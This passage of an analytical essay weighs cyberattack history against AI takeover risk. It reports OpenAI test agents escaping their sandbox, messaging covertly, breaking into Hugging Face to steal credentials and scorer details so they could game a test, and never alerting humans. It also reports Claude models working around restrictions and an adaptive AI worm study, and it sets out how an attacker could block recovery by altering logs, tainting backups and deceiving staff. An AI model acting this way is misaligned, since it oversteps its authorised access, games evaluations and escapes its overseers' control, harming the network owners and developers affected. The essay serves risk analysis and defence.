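The leak also provides some evidence against Halstead and Righetti. For a month or two, anyone could download the NSA's tools while many computers remained unpatched, yet no hobbyist or criminal gang released a destructive worm on the scale of WannaCry. Halstead and Righetti acknowledge this and conclude that turning the tools into such a worm must be hard too. An unidentified developer did build a worm, EternalRocks, from seven of the stolen tools. It had no destructive payload, and its developer shut it down within weeks, after the media noticed it.

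They then estimated how likely different kinds of attackers are to be able to build a destructive worm within a year, and how likely it is that at least one attacker of each kind would release one if it could. For the second estimate, they also asked four security experts and 13 superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions.

| Attacker | Estimated number | Able to build one | At least one willing: authors | Experts (median) | Superforecasters (median) |
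|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist hackers | about 1 million | about 0% | 99% | 90% | 99% |
| Professional hackers working alone | 10,000–100,000 | about 0% | 85% | 85% | 99% |
| Major criminal or terrorist groups | 100–1,000 | 0.1–5% | 4% | 60% | 90% |
| States such as North Korea and Iran | 10–50 | 5–60% | 4% | 57% | 18% |
| The United States, China, Russia and similar | about 5 | 90–100% | 3% | 35% | 5% |

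In their model, both restraint and lack of ability limit the damage, but for different attackers. The yearly chance of an attack from each kind of attacker is the chance that it is able to attack times the chance that it is willing. This is close to zero for hobbyists because they lack the ability, and about 3% for the most capable states because they hold back.

The estimate of the states' restraint is the less certain one. If we combine all five rows and use the midpoints of the ability ranges, the chance of an attack per year is about 4% with the authors' figures for willingness, 12% with the superforecasters' and 46% with the experts'. The experts' figure looks too high, because Johansmeyer's list has no destructive worm from 2018 through 2023. At 46% a year, the chance of six years without one would be only about 2%. But this test can't distinguish between 4% and 12%.

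Hobbyists are so likely to include someone willing to release a destructive worm mostly because there are so many of them. Restraint is far more reliable when only a handful of actors have to show it. Suppose one hacker in 100,000 would release such a worm in a given year, for politics, to prove a point or out of spite. A million hobbyists would include about ten such people. If five governments were each equally likely to release one, almost certainly none would.

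Criminal gangs have more to lose, and worms suit them badly. A gang that spreads a worm across the world draws police from many countries, and the worm may infect the country that shelters the gang. North Korea has also earned much more from attacks on chosen targets than from the WannaCry worm. It stole $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank and up to $1.5 billion from a cryptocurrency exchange.

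AI could change the top two rows without giving anyone a new motive. Halstead and Righetti asked what would happen if an AI model enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop elite exploits with three months' work, and anyone could download that model without safeguards. They calculated that this would add $1 billion to $10 billion a year in expected damage from the first major worm alone. The people they surveyed roughly tripled their median estimate of the chance that a worm would do at least $10 billion in damage in 2026.

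The median expert expected AI to reach this level in 2031, and the median superforecaster in 2029. Both forecasts predate Anthropic's Mythos model, and the researchers say they now look conservative. Defenders may also be losing the advantage that drove the amateurs out. Healey reports that attackers now start exploiting a newly disclosed flaw within about three hours, down from ten months five years ago. Organizations take 243 days on average to install a patch. He expects conditions like those of the early 2000s to return until AI has helped defenders fix the old flaws.

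A hobbyist making a worm of this kind would need only an AI that follows instructions, even if it isn't misaligned. The worm would refute the reassuring version of the internet security analogy, in which society keeps up with every new threat, but it would not be evidence about AI takeover.

### Restraint that depends on peace

Grey and Segerie are concerned with the bottom of the table. They call a devastating attack that someone could carry out but hasn't a "cyberattack overhang", and their example is the attack that Chinese hackers inside American infrastructure could launch.

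The best-known group of such hackers is Volt Typhoon. In February 2024, American agencies and their allies warned that it had broken into the networks of communications, energy, transport and water organizations, sometimes keeping its access for at least five years. Its choice of targets made little sense for ordinary spying, so the agencies concluded that it was preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis or war, a practice called pre-positioning.

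How well the example supports Grey and Segerie depends on what the hackers could do with their access. Getting into a water company's office computers is much easier than stopping its pumps for a month. Halstead and Righetti cite a former head of the CIA who said the operation behind Stuxnet, the American and Israeli worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, cost $1 billion to $2 billion, including spying and tests on mock centrifuges. China could afford such an operation many times over, but nobody outside the Chinese government knows how much of this work it has done.

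Ukraine is the best evidence of what happens when war begins. Russia's prepared cyberattacks were smaller than many people had feared, and its missiles later did far more damage to the grid than its hackers ever had. But Ukraine had years of practice defending against cyberattacks by then, and an attacker might use more of its best cyberattacks against a country that is hard to reach with missiles.

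If China is holding back, the lack of major damage in peacetime is weak evidence of what it would do in a war, and the internet has not yet been through a war between the most capable states. Halstead and Righetti cite forecasts that put the risk of such a war at 0.4% to 4% a year, which implies an 8% to 56% chance of at least one over 20 years.

Insurers have had to consider how much damage a cyberattack could do, because they would have to pay the claims. In 2019, Lloyd's published scenarios in which a worm infects between 250,000 and 613,000 companies and causes losses of $85 billion to $193 billion. In 2022, it excluded severe state-backed attacks from coverage. AI as Normal Technology quotes its reason, that losses could "greatly exceed what the insurance market is able to absorb".

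Insurers often exclude wars because a single war, however rare, can hit thousands of customers at once and bankrupt the insurer. Lloyd's could exclude the most severe state-backed cyberattacks for the same reason, without considering them likely. But the price of a cyber policy now leaves out the risk of those attacks. A hospital could lower its premium by defending against the ransomware gangs that attack hospitals every week and still be helpless against an attack by a hostile state.

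### Motive against ability

The table below sorts the attackers by what they wanted and what they could do. "Large" ability means an attacker could hit many organizations at about the same time, whether or not it did as much damage as it could.

| Motive | Limited ability | Large ability |
|---|---|---|
| Parasitic | DarkSide and most ransomware gangs | Conficker's makers; North Korea with WannaCry; the SolarWinds spies |
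| Destructive | Hobbyists since about 2005 who would release a major worm but can't build one | Some worm authors of 1999–2004; Russia with NotPetya, the grid attacks and Viasat; Volt Typhoon, if war comes |
| Takeover-seeking | Terry Childs in San Francisco, 2008 | No known case |

Morris fits none of the rows, since he apparently wanted only to measure the network, and nobody knows where Slammer's author belongs.

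Terry Childs, an engineer who ran San Francisco's city network, refused to give his managers the passwords during a dispute in July 2008. The network kept running, but for 12 days nobody else could administer it. He gave the passwords to the mayor, who visited him in jail. Childs said he was protecting the network from incompetent people, so "takeover" may overstate what he did. But he kept the machines working while shutting out their owners, and a takeover-seeking AI might do the same on a much larger scale.

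No case combines a takeover motive with great ability. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were skilled, but they were trying to find out how an evaluation was grading them. Russia came closer in 2022, when it occupied the Ukrainian city of Kherson and had local internet traffic routed through Russia. But it did this with soldiers, and Ukraine recovered the city that November.

The empty cell is some evidence that such attacks are rare. Thirty-eight years have passed since the Morris worm. If the chance of a takeover attempt by a highly capable attacker had been 8% in each of those years, there would have been only about a 4% chance of seeing none. So the yearly chance was probably below 8% while all the attackers were human, but this estimate can't be applied to AI systems that might have aims of their own.

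The empty cell is no evidence of how such an attempt would end, because defenders have never had to defeat anyone in it. The most encouraging interpretation is that capable governments considered seizing a rival's networks permanently and decided it wouldn't work, since the owners could disconnect their machines and reinstall the software. An AI would face the same obstacle. But governments may also have held back because they expected a missile strike in response, or because spying already gave them what they wanted, and those reasons might not apply to an AI.

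## What recovery from an attack depends on

Owners have to know that something is wrong before they can disconnect their machines and reinstall the software. They also need clean software, a way to deliver it and people they can trust to do the work. An attacker who took these away could make a temporary disruption permanent.

Recovery has roughly six steps, which often overlap.

| Step | What it needs | How an attacker could prevent it |
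|---|---|---|
| Notice the attack | Records the attacker can't alter, and someone who reads them | Delete logs or show false readings |
| Cut it off | A list of affected machines and a way to disconnect them | Spread faster than people can act, or lock out administrators |
| Find the cause | Logs, samples of the malicious code, skilled analysts | Erase traces or plant misleading ones |
| Restore from clean copies | Intact software and data, working machines, many hands | Destroy the copies or tamper with them in advance |
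| Patch | A fix and a channel for delivering it | Seize the channel |
| Keep the attacker out | New passwords and keys, continued monitoring | Keep hidden accounts or recruit someone on the staff |

A mistake at one step of recovery can undo the work of another. A company that restores its files before it finds the cause may lose them again. If it sends out new passwords while the intruder is still reading its email, the intruder gets them too. Recovery also depends on how well the owners know their own network. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that intruders study an organization's directory, the database that controls who may use what, and sometimes come to understand it better than the organization does.

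### Maersk after NotPetya

On June 27, 2017, Adam Banks, the technology chief of the shipping company Maersk, learned that some offices hadn't started work when they should have and others were suddenly logging off. He ruled out holidays and bad weather as causes, then ordered the whole network shut down, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025* (2025).

Maersk's shutdown took six to eight hours. Banks said in Computer Weekly's *NotPetya offers industry-wide lessons, says Maersk's tech chief* (2019) that NotPetya had infected 55,000 of the company's computers in seven minutes, and then had almost nothing left to infect. Maersk had installed the patch for the stolen NSA exploit. But a day before the worm arrived, an administrator had logged on to the machine it infected first, and the worm stole the password and used it on the other machines. Banks guesses that Maersk would have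 lost only 400 or 500 machines if administrators had been given administrator rights only for short, approved periods.

Maersk's ships kept sailing, but affected terminals couldn't move cargo for up to two days. *Cyberattack cost Maersk as much as $300 million* (Los Angeles Times, 2017) describes employees improvising with WhatsApp and Post-it notes. Port authorities let Maersk move goods for four weeks without customs clearance and file the paperwork later. Banks says this is why 95% of containers still arrived on time.

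The directory was the hardest thing to replace. More than a hundred servers held copies of it, and each copy was a backup for the others. This works well when one server breaks, but NotPetya wiped every copy it could reach. One survived because a power cut had taken its server offline.

Andy Greenberg, a *Wired* reporter who spent months investigating the attack, said on Jack Rhysider's podcast that the server was in Ghana. By his account, the connection there was too slow to send the data to Britain and the Ghanaian staff lacked the right visas, so they flew to Nigeria and handed the data to colleagues, who carried it to a recovery center in Maidenhead, near London. Banks puts the server in Lagos, Nigeria, as does Andy Powell, who later became Maersk's head of security, in The Daily Swig's *Serendipity intervened to rescue world's largest shipping conglomerate in 2017*.

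Maersk would probably have recovered even without the power cut, although people often tell the story as if it had saved the company. Banks estimates that the power cut saved up to four weeks, and without it the disruption that summer would have been much worse. The worm attacked only Windows machines, so Maersk's mainframes and data storage were intact. Backups of other data also survived, although the index to them was on an infected server.

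Microsoft found the key for one of the infected machines, but this took 22,000 hours of computing time by Rhysider's account. At that rate, unlocking 49,000 machines would have taken about a billion hours, so Maersk rebuilt everything. Banks says 10,000 people from Deloitte and IBM joined his own staff of 2,000. Deloitte's *Delivering sustainable transformation* mentions a team of just over 130, which is hard to reconcile with his figure unless IBM sent nearly everyone else. Salespeople learned to set up computers. When shops ran out of USB sticks, Microsoft, IBM and Deloitte sent the clean software over their own networks to their local offices, which copied it onto sticks there.

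How long the recovery took depends on what counts as finished. Maersk restored the directory in nine days. ITPro's *Maersk rebuilt hefty IT infrastructure a mere 10 days after NotPetya attack* reports that its chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, said the company had reinstalled 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications in ten days. He thought the job would normally take six months, and said the volume of goods had dropped by only 20% in the meantime, according to Supply Chain Dive. The chief executive told investors that business was back to normal after two weeks. Deloitte says the rebuilding took five weeks, and Banks says three months passed before everything worked.

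Estimates of the cost have grown over time. Maersk first expected to lose $200 million to $300 million, and in November 2017 it put the damage to its profit at $250 million to $300 million (Walker, 2017, *Maersk Slides to 3Q Net Loss After Booking Impairment Charge*). In 2019 Banks cited $350 million in lost revenue, and in 2025 he cited $700 million for the attack and recovery, excluding lost revenue. Even the highest figure was bearable for a company of this size. In Maersk's *Interim Report Q3 2017* (2017), the chief executive blamed the recovery for a 2.5% drop in container volumes and a 3.9% rise in unit costs, while revenue from transport and logistics grew by 14%.

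### Nobody fought the rebuilding

On the first day, Banks sent a few analysts to a café to find out whether someone had targeted Maersk. He could think of several possible attackers, since the company burns a lot of fuel, works for the American military and competes with Chinese state firms. But according to Powell, in Infosecurity Magazine's *#GartnerSEC*, Maersk was "the collateral victim of a state-sponsored attack".

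Neither Banks nor Powell describes any attempt to stop the rebuilding. Rhysider heard that the hackers had been in touch with Maersk and were surprised at how far the worm had spread. This is hearsay, but it is consistent with the Russians' aim, which was to hurt Ukraine. They had little reason to care how soon a Danish company got its computers back.

An attacker who did care about stopping the recovery would have had plenty of targets. The staff were coordinating through WhatsApp on their own phones, where an impostor could have joined a group. They were also using USB sticks to install the same clean build on every new computer, so a hidden change to that build would have spread the infection to all of them.

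The surviving directory would also have been much less likely to survive an attacker who chose when to strike. Suppose that each of 100 servers is offline 1% of the time, independently of the others. There is about a 63% chance that at least one is offline at any given moment, so a worm that strikes at random will often miss a copy. An attacker watching the network can wait until all 100 are connected, which is the case more than a third of the time.

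An intruder who waits before attacking can also make backups unsafe to restore. If the intruder has been inside for a year and the company keeps its backups for six months, every backup may contain the intruder's hidden accounts. NotPetya, by contrast, did its damage within minutes of arriving, so any backup from the day before was safe to use.

Ransomware gangs are a partial precedent for an AI that tries to prevent recovery. They often try to destroy backups, because a victim with good backups has less reason to pay. But they keep a key that unlocks the files and want to sell it. Defenders have much less experience with an attacker who destroys the backups and has nothing to sell.

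### How a repair cut off the Viking 1 lander

In November 1982 NASA lost contact with the Viking 1 lander on Mars because of a software update. The lander had been working there since 1976, and its batteries were wearing out. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) could still reprogram it by radio, so they sent new instructions for charging the batteries. The instructions overwrote data the lander used to point its antenna at Earth. *Telecommunications and Data Acquisition Systems Support for the Viking 1975 Mission* (Mudgway, 1983) dates the update to November 19, while NASA gives November 11 as the lander's last day.

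The engineers soon worked out what had probably gone wrong and knew what to correct. But the correction had to go through an antenna that no longer pointed at Earth, because one of the lander's two receivers had already failed and the other was permanently connected to that antenna. They calculated where the antenna might be pointing, raised the transmitter's power to 80 kilowatts and wrote new software to send long series of commands automatically. They tried this for four months and received no reply.

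They had even prepared for a loss of contact by installing a program in January 1982 that would make the lander transmit by itself if it received nothing for about two months. But they wrote the program in case the remaining receiver failed, and it relied on the same antenna. JPL's *Attempts to Communicate to Viking Lander 1 Concluded* (1983) announced a last plan to listen for the automatic signal in May 1983, but NASA never regained contact.

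Most damage leaves people about as able to make repairs as before. If someone deletes a customer database, the engineers still have their tools and can try again when an attempt fails. If each attempt has a 50% chance of success, the chance of success within five attempts is 97%, and it approaches 100% with more attempts. But if an attacker damages the means of repair between attempts, so that the chance of success halves after each failure, to 25%, then 12.5%, and so on, there is about a 29% chance that the engineers never succeed, even with unlimited attempts.

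Viking's engineers damaged the antenna data by accident. An attacker could deliberately search for a part that every repair has to go through, such as a company's directory or update server, and leave everything else running. A takeover-seeking agent would have good reason to do this, because it would want to keep using the machines while preventing their repair.

### What a digital attacker can't reach

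The comparison with Viking has an obvious weakness. Nobody could walk over to the lander and turn its antenna, but people can physically reach almost all computers on Earth. During the attack on Maersk, employees ran through the headquarters unplugging machines and jumped over turnstiles that had stopped working. An attacker with no body can't physically stop someone from pulling a plug, alter a disk in a locked cupboard, or get into a network that has no connection to the one it controls.

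Recovery from an attack on one company seems almost always possible. Even if an AI had fought Maersk's recovery at every step, the company could eventually have bought new computers, set them up in a building with no outside connection and typed in its customer list from paper invoices. This would have been very expensive, and some companies would have gone bankrupt first, but people would still have been able to do the work.

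Attacks on many companies at once are more worrying, because Maersk relied so heavily on others to recover. When Banks called Microsoft's chief executive, he learned that others had already called that day. NotPetya hit about 7,000 companies, but there were still enough engineers, laptops and working networks to meet the demand. If the attacker had also disabled Microsoft, IBM and Deloitte, Maersk would have lost most of its helpers and the networks that delivered its clean software.

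Offline copies are also less common than people might expect. Banks said in 2019 that companies had spent millions replacing tape with online backups, and that any backup attached to the network was no longer safe. A company with its own machines can disconnect a backup each week, but Banks thought cloud providers hadn't yet found a good way to do the same, because reconnecting was the difficult part. Customers can't unplug machines in a cloud provider's data center either, so increasingly only the staff of a few large companies have physical access.

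Those staff can be deceived. In 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call in which the other participants were AI-generated fakes of colleagues. A similar call could have persuaded an administrator in West Africa to reconnect Maersk's last directory server.

They can also take bribes. In 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase disclosed that criminals had bribed some of its overseas support workers to steal customer data. But offering a bribe is risky. In 2020 a Russian man offered a Tesla employee in Nevada $1 million to put malicious software on the company's network. The employee told Tesla, and the FBI arrested the man.

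Human custodians are a real obstacle to an AI, but one it could get past. Requiring three people at separate organizations to approve any change to an offline copy would help a great deal against bribery, because one honest person is enough to expose the scheme. It would help less against deception, since the same false emergency might fool all three. The best protection is probably to keep some copies that nobody can change, along with people who have practiced using them when anything they hear by phone or see on a screen might be false. Maersk had no plan for losing all its computers at once, and few organizations rehearse for being unable to trust their own messages.

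### Less time to patch

Defenders could once survive patching a flaw weeks after attackers had learned to exploit it. People assumed they would have time to fix a flaw after it became known. *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (Bruce Schneier, Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron, Schneier on Security, 2025) argues that this is no longer true, because AI agents can now find flaws and attack them at computer speed.

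Installing patches is still slow, partly for good reasons. Large organizations test updates before using them because a bad one can stop the whole business. Some devices never get patched. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* (April 2026) points to internet-connected cameras, refrigerators and industrial equipment, many of which have no security team supporting them or can't accept patches. Some of that industrial equipment helps run power grids and oil pipelines.

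AI also helps defenders, but so far it has helped them more with finding flaws than with fixing them. *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?*, an essay on Schneier on Security, notes that Mozilla used Mythos to find 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox and then fixed them. Schneier warns that finding and exploiting flaws seems easier than finding and fixing them, and that many systems stay unpatched even when a patch exists. Mozilla has paid engineers and a browser that updates itself, but a lot of the world's software depends on a few volunteers.

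A simple model, with invented numbers, gives an idea of how much unpatched machines matter when an attacker keeps coming back. Let v be the share of machines that remain vulnerable, and i the share currently infected. Each infected machine would infect b others a day if all the others were clean and vulnerable, and owners clean infected machines at a rate c per day. New infections then come to b × i × (v − i) a day, and cleaned machines to c × i. The two balance when

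i = v − c/b

If c/b is larger than v, the infection dies out. The table uses b = 2.

| Machines patched | Still infected if owners clean 50% a day | Still infected if the attacker cuts this to 25% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 88% |
| 70% | 5% | 18% |
| 80% | None | 8% |
| 90% | None | None |

In the middle column, patching 80% of machines eliminates the infection. If the attacker can halve the speed of cleaning, for instance by disabling detection tools, patching 80% leaves 8% of machines infected indefinitely. Devices that can't be patched would then determine whether the infection persists, because they may keep owners from ever patching 90% of machines.

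Schneier expects defenders to win in the long run. New software should contain fewer flaws, and he imagines a "self-healing network" in which AI agents find and patch vulnerabilities automatically. This would speed up patching and cleaning. But he also expects attackers to try to manipulate the defensive AIs, and he isn't sure anyone can fully prevent it. Such a network would need to let AI agents change software everywhere, quickly and with little human review. If those agents were misaligned, they would already control the main means of repair.

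### Updates rely on cryptography

Computers usually rely on digital signatures to tell real updates from forgeries. The software company signs the update with a secret key, and the computer checks the signature with a matching public key before installing anything. An attacker who could forge signatures could send malicious updates that computers would accept as genuine. NotPetya's makers got a similar result by taking over one Ukrainian company's update server. Breaking a widely used signature method could expose the customers of many companies at once.

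Suppose an AI found a mathematical weakness in a digital signature method that many software companies use. The US government has published newer signature standards designed to resist quantum computers, so companies might have a replacement ready, unless the weakness affected that too. They would still have to get it onto their customers' machines.

Recovery would then depend heavily on whether software companies replaced the old signature method before attackers could forge signatures. A company can replace the method by sending an update signed with it, which is safe only while nobody else can forge that signature. After that, computers can't distinguish the company's update from an attacker's. The owners are then in much the same position as Viking's engineers, except that they can still go to each machine and install the new software by hand. Some devices have the old method built permanently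 into their chips, so their owners would have to replace the hardware.

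## How AI agents behaved when they broke into real networks

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, had to rebuild servers and replace stolen credentials after AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into its network. The intrusion is the best evidence so far of what AI agents do inside someone else's network, because investigators could read the agents' reasoning as well as their commands.

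### A test that many of the agents could not pass

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, using a test called ExploitGym. Each task gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent must use to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. Some tasks are impossible because the flaw doesn't lead to the flag. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198.

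OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone and without internet access, but some found a way to leave messages for the others, and then a way out of the test environment. The most detailed account of what followed is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two staff members of the nonprofit evaluator and a researcher from Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between July 8 and July 13, and that about 700 of these joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the attackers ran on an internal research model. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with some of its safeguards switched off.

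In *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) quotes a report in which Hugging Face concluded that the agents had come to steal the test's solutions. METR read the agents' reasoning and concluded that they mainly hoped to find information there about an automated scorer that would help them fool it. Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would also check how they got the flag and fail them for cheating.

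METR used AI to classify the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack during the busiest hour. An agent could have several.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

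The scorer was the main motive for around 60 of them, and solutions or records for around 30, so Hugging Face's guess was close. These counts are rough. The investigators had no time to check them in detail, and they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for the analysis, although it was one of the two models involved in the attack.

The agents could have passed the test without the attack by submitting the flags they already had, because OpenAI's version didn't check how an agent had got its flag.

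Many of the agents knew they were doing something they shouldn't. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was outside its task but continued because the task was impossible and other agents were attacking too. A few refused to take part. None alerted a human, and METR found at most six that considered it.

### What the agents took and changed

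Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions. The daily counts come from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

| Date in July | Recovered actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3,779 | Setting up a base on an outside computer |
| 10 | 1,135 | Looking for ways in, and finding exposed Hugging Face credentials |
| 11 | 7,677 | Entering Hugging Face's servers and spreading |
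| 12 | 3,892 | Reaching more internal systems and private code |
| 13 | 1,130 | Copying data and trying to keep access, until Hugging Face cut them off |

Published accounts disagree about when the attack began because they count from different events. OpenAI counts from July 8, when the agents got back onto the internet after an earlier escape. Hugging Face counts from the first action it could recover, early on July 9, when the agents were still on another company's machines. The agents first extracted data from Hugging Face's servers on July 11. The campaign Hugging Face reconstructed lasted four and a half days, but the agents spent only a little over two of them inside Hugging Face's systems.

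The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. They also collected passwords and keys for other systems, including the company's internal messaging. Yet the only customer content they opened was five datasets whose names suggested a connection with the test. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign of tampering with the models and datasets it offers to the public, an obvious target for anyone who wanted to harm its users.

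The agents did more than look around. OpenAI found that they had edited a private code repository and proposed the edit for inclusion, and METR adds that they gave it a harmless-sounding description. Nobody accepted the edit, so it never reached a working product. The agents also started their own programs on Hugging Face's machines and copied some private test data into public datasets. However, noze reports that they read an internal database without changing it and that Hugging Face's review found no unauthorized changes to its code.

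Nobody has reported that the agents destroyed any of Hugging Face's data. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's report, said that the agent ran every destructive cloud command as a dry run, which simulates the command without carrying it out (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). Carreira took this as a sign of caution, but a dry run is also a convenient way to find out what a stolen key allows. The agents' reasoning contains better evidence of caution. One agent found a key that could delete Hugging Face's servers and decided that using it would be too great an ethical risk, though it went on using other stolen credentials.

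The agents did more obvious damage at OpenAI. In the days before July 4, they sent so much traffic through an internal software service that it crashed. They had been using the service to exchange messages, which were lost when OpenAI rebuilt it. A single parasitic attacker would have had good reason to put less load on a service it needed. But with so many agents sharing the service, each added little to the overload, so needing the service didn't stop them from crashing it.

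### How the intrusion ended

Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring flagged the intrusion. Several of the company's security tools had picked up signs earlier, but it hadn't connected the signs in time, as noze recounts. Hugging Face cut the agents off on July 13. It also replaced the stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected servers. When its staff asked commercial AI models to help analyze the attack, the models refused because the records were full of attack code. The staff then used an open-weight model, one that anyone can download, on their own machines.

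By then the attack was already weakening. At about 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, including all eleven that METR identified as the most important coordinators. The investigators don't know why. Some of the remaining agents noticed that their stolen credentials had stopped working. One decided to wait, and another posted on the message board that its key no longer worked.

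This is weak evidence that AI intruders give up easily. The agents had installed self-restarting software on eleven of Hugging Face's servers, so they made some effort to keep their access. Hugging Face also never had to remove the whole group of agents while the group's coordinators were still running.

OpenAI took a week after the Hugging Face intrusion ended to recognize the intruders as its own agents. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its data was affected. On July 19 a security alert led OpenAI to investigate agents inside its own network, where they had continued hacking after losing access to Hugging Face. On July 20 its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and the two companies realized that they were probably investigating the same intruders. OpenAI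 said so publicly on July 21.

OpenAI could have found out much sooner. One of its teams had noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May. On June 27, an alert led responders to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. After the July 4 crash, OpenAI closed some of the holes and resumed testing on July 7. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

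An incomplete cleanup can also help the next intruder, as happened inside OpenAI's network. On July 19, agents that ran on a different model and had taken no part in the first break-in found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind. They used these to regain administrator access without having to repeat the break-in.

### Medicare and the false police tip

Two other cases from 2026 seem to have done less damage, but the people affected took longer to find out. In June an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

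Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by American government agencies. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

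One of these actions needed no break-in. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Fortune, October 2026) reported that the tip was marked as spam. It might have wasted detectives' time if they had believed it, but it couldn't have damaged a computer.

### Which kind of attacker were they?

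The agents that attacked Hugging Face behaved like parasites in some ways. They needed its servers to keep responding, and they used its public datasets to pass commands and results. But they had no stake in the company's survival, because they would have had no use for it once they learned how to fool the scorer.

There is more evidence that they were seeking power. Two-thirds of the agents in METR's sample sought infrastructure or credentials, and OpenAI observed that some had stopped thinking about their own tasks and were collecting access that might be useful to the group. This is a small-scale example of what Carlsmith's argument predicts, since the agents sought power for a goal as modest as a test score. But they used it mainly to search for clues about the scorer, and nobody has reported that they tried to lock out Hugging Face's staff. Some also volunteered for experiments that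 were likely to end their runs. One coordinator told a volunteer to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath". A group seeking takeover could also sacrifice members, as armies do, so this is weaker evidence against a takeover attempt than how the agents used their access.

Grouping the agents with the makers of NotPetya would be misleading, even though destructive attackers include those who don't care about damage. NotPetya's makers had to break things to succeed, whereas the agents could have got everything they wanted from Hugging Face without breaking anything.

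Task-driven indifference makes more sense as a separate motive. An indifferent intruder pursues a narrow task without regard for what happens to the network. It leaves most things alone because they are irrelevant to the task, but breaks whatever is in the way. The agents' choice of datasets and the crash at OpenAI both fit this description well. The agents also tried to bring down the programs they were supposed to hack, so that easier versions would replace them.

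The agents were probably mostly indifferent to ethics. METR found that ethical concerns only rarely changed what they did. Some agents did have scruples, however. One proposed to the group that they email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. Another vetoed this as social engineering, the hacker's term for tricking people, and the first agent obeyed. According to OpenAI, some agents even took destructive action to stop others from transferring private data.

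This behavior shows how these agents acted at their level of ability. The agents had no realistic chance of gaining lasting control over anything important, so they were far too weak for a takeover attempt to be worthwhile, even for an AI that wanted one.

### What would limit harm from indifference?

The agents feared failing the test, but fear of people did little to restrain them. They often reasoned about getting past automated security checks but very rarely about hiding from humans.

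The main thing protecting Hugging Face was that the agents had nothing to gain from wrecking it. Whether an agent has something to gain depends entirely on its task. An agent told to free up storage space could gain from deleting a company's backups, and one that had to finish a job by midnight could gain from shutting down everyone else's jobs.

Even very slight concern for others could help restrain an agent. Suppose that passing a test is worth $1,000 to an agent, and that a destructive shortcut would raise its chance of passing by one percentage point, making the shortcut worth $10. An agent that gives no weight to other people's losses takes the shortcut even if it costs a company $10 million. If the agent counts those losses at just 0.01% of their value, the $10 million counts as $1,000, and it doesn't take the shortcut. But it would still take one that did $50,000 of damage, because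 that counts as only $5, less than the $10 it gains.

So slight scruples could prevent disasters while allowing a lot of ordinary harm. Something similar happened at Hugging Face, where an agent wouldn't delete servers but kept using stolen credentials. But scruples help only if the agent foresees the harm, and the agents that crashed OpenAI's service probably didn't.

Developers can add limits from outside the model. OpenAI found that running the model with ChatGPT's instructions and software could reduce its tendency to attack infrastructure during this test more than a hundredfold. It also found that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. Stopping rules should help too, since the agents that caused most of the trouble had impossible tasks and very large reasoning budgets.

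A ransomware gang holds back because it needs to get paid, whether or not anyone is watching. An indifferent agent is held back only when its developer remembers to apply limits, and OpenAI had left several off.

### A worm that carries its own AI model

Removing such limits is easier for someone who runs an open-weight model on their own or other people's machines. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, by Guan, Blanchard and colleagues at the University of Toronto, the University of Cambridge and elsewhere, describes a worm that runs an AI model on the machines it infects and uses the model to work out a separate attack on each new target. The researchers tested the worm in an isolated network.

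The network had 33 machines, including Linux servers, Windows computers and small internet-connected devices. The researchers gave them weaknesses that are common in real company networks. They released the worm 15 times and let it run for seven days each time without human help. On average it copied itself to 20.4 machines, or 62% of the network. It also read published warnings about three flaws that became public after the model's training ended, and exploited them. A worm like WannaCry relies on a fixed set of flaws, so installing one patch can stop it, but this one could look for another way in.

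The researchers planted the weaknesses themselves, so the 62% can't be applied to the internet. Real networks also have owners who would respond. But the researchers deliberately left out features that would have helped the worm hide.

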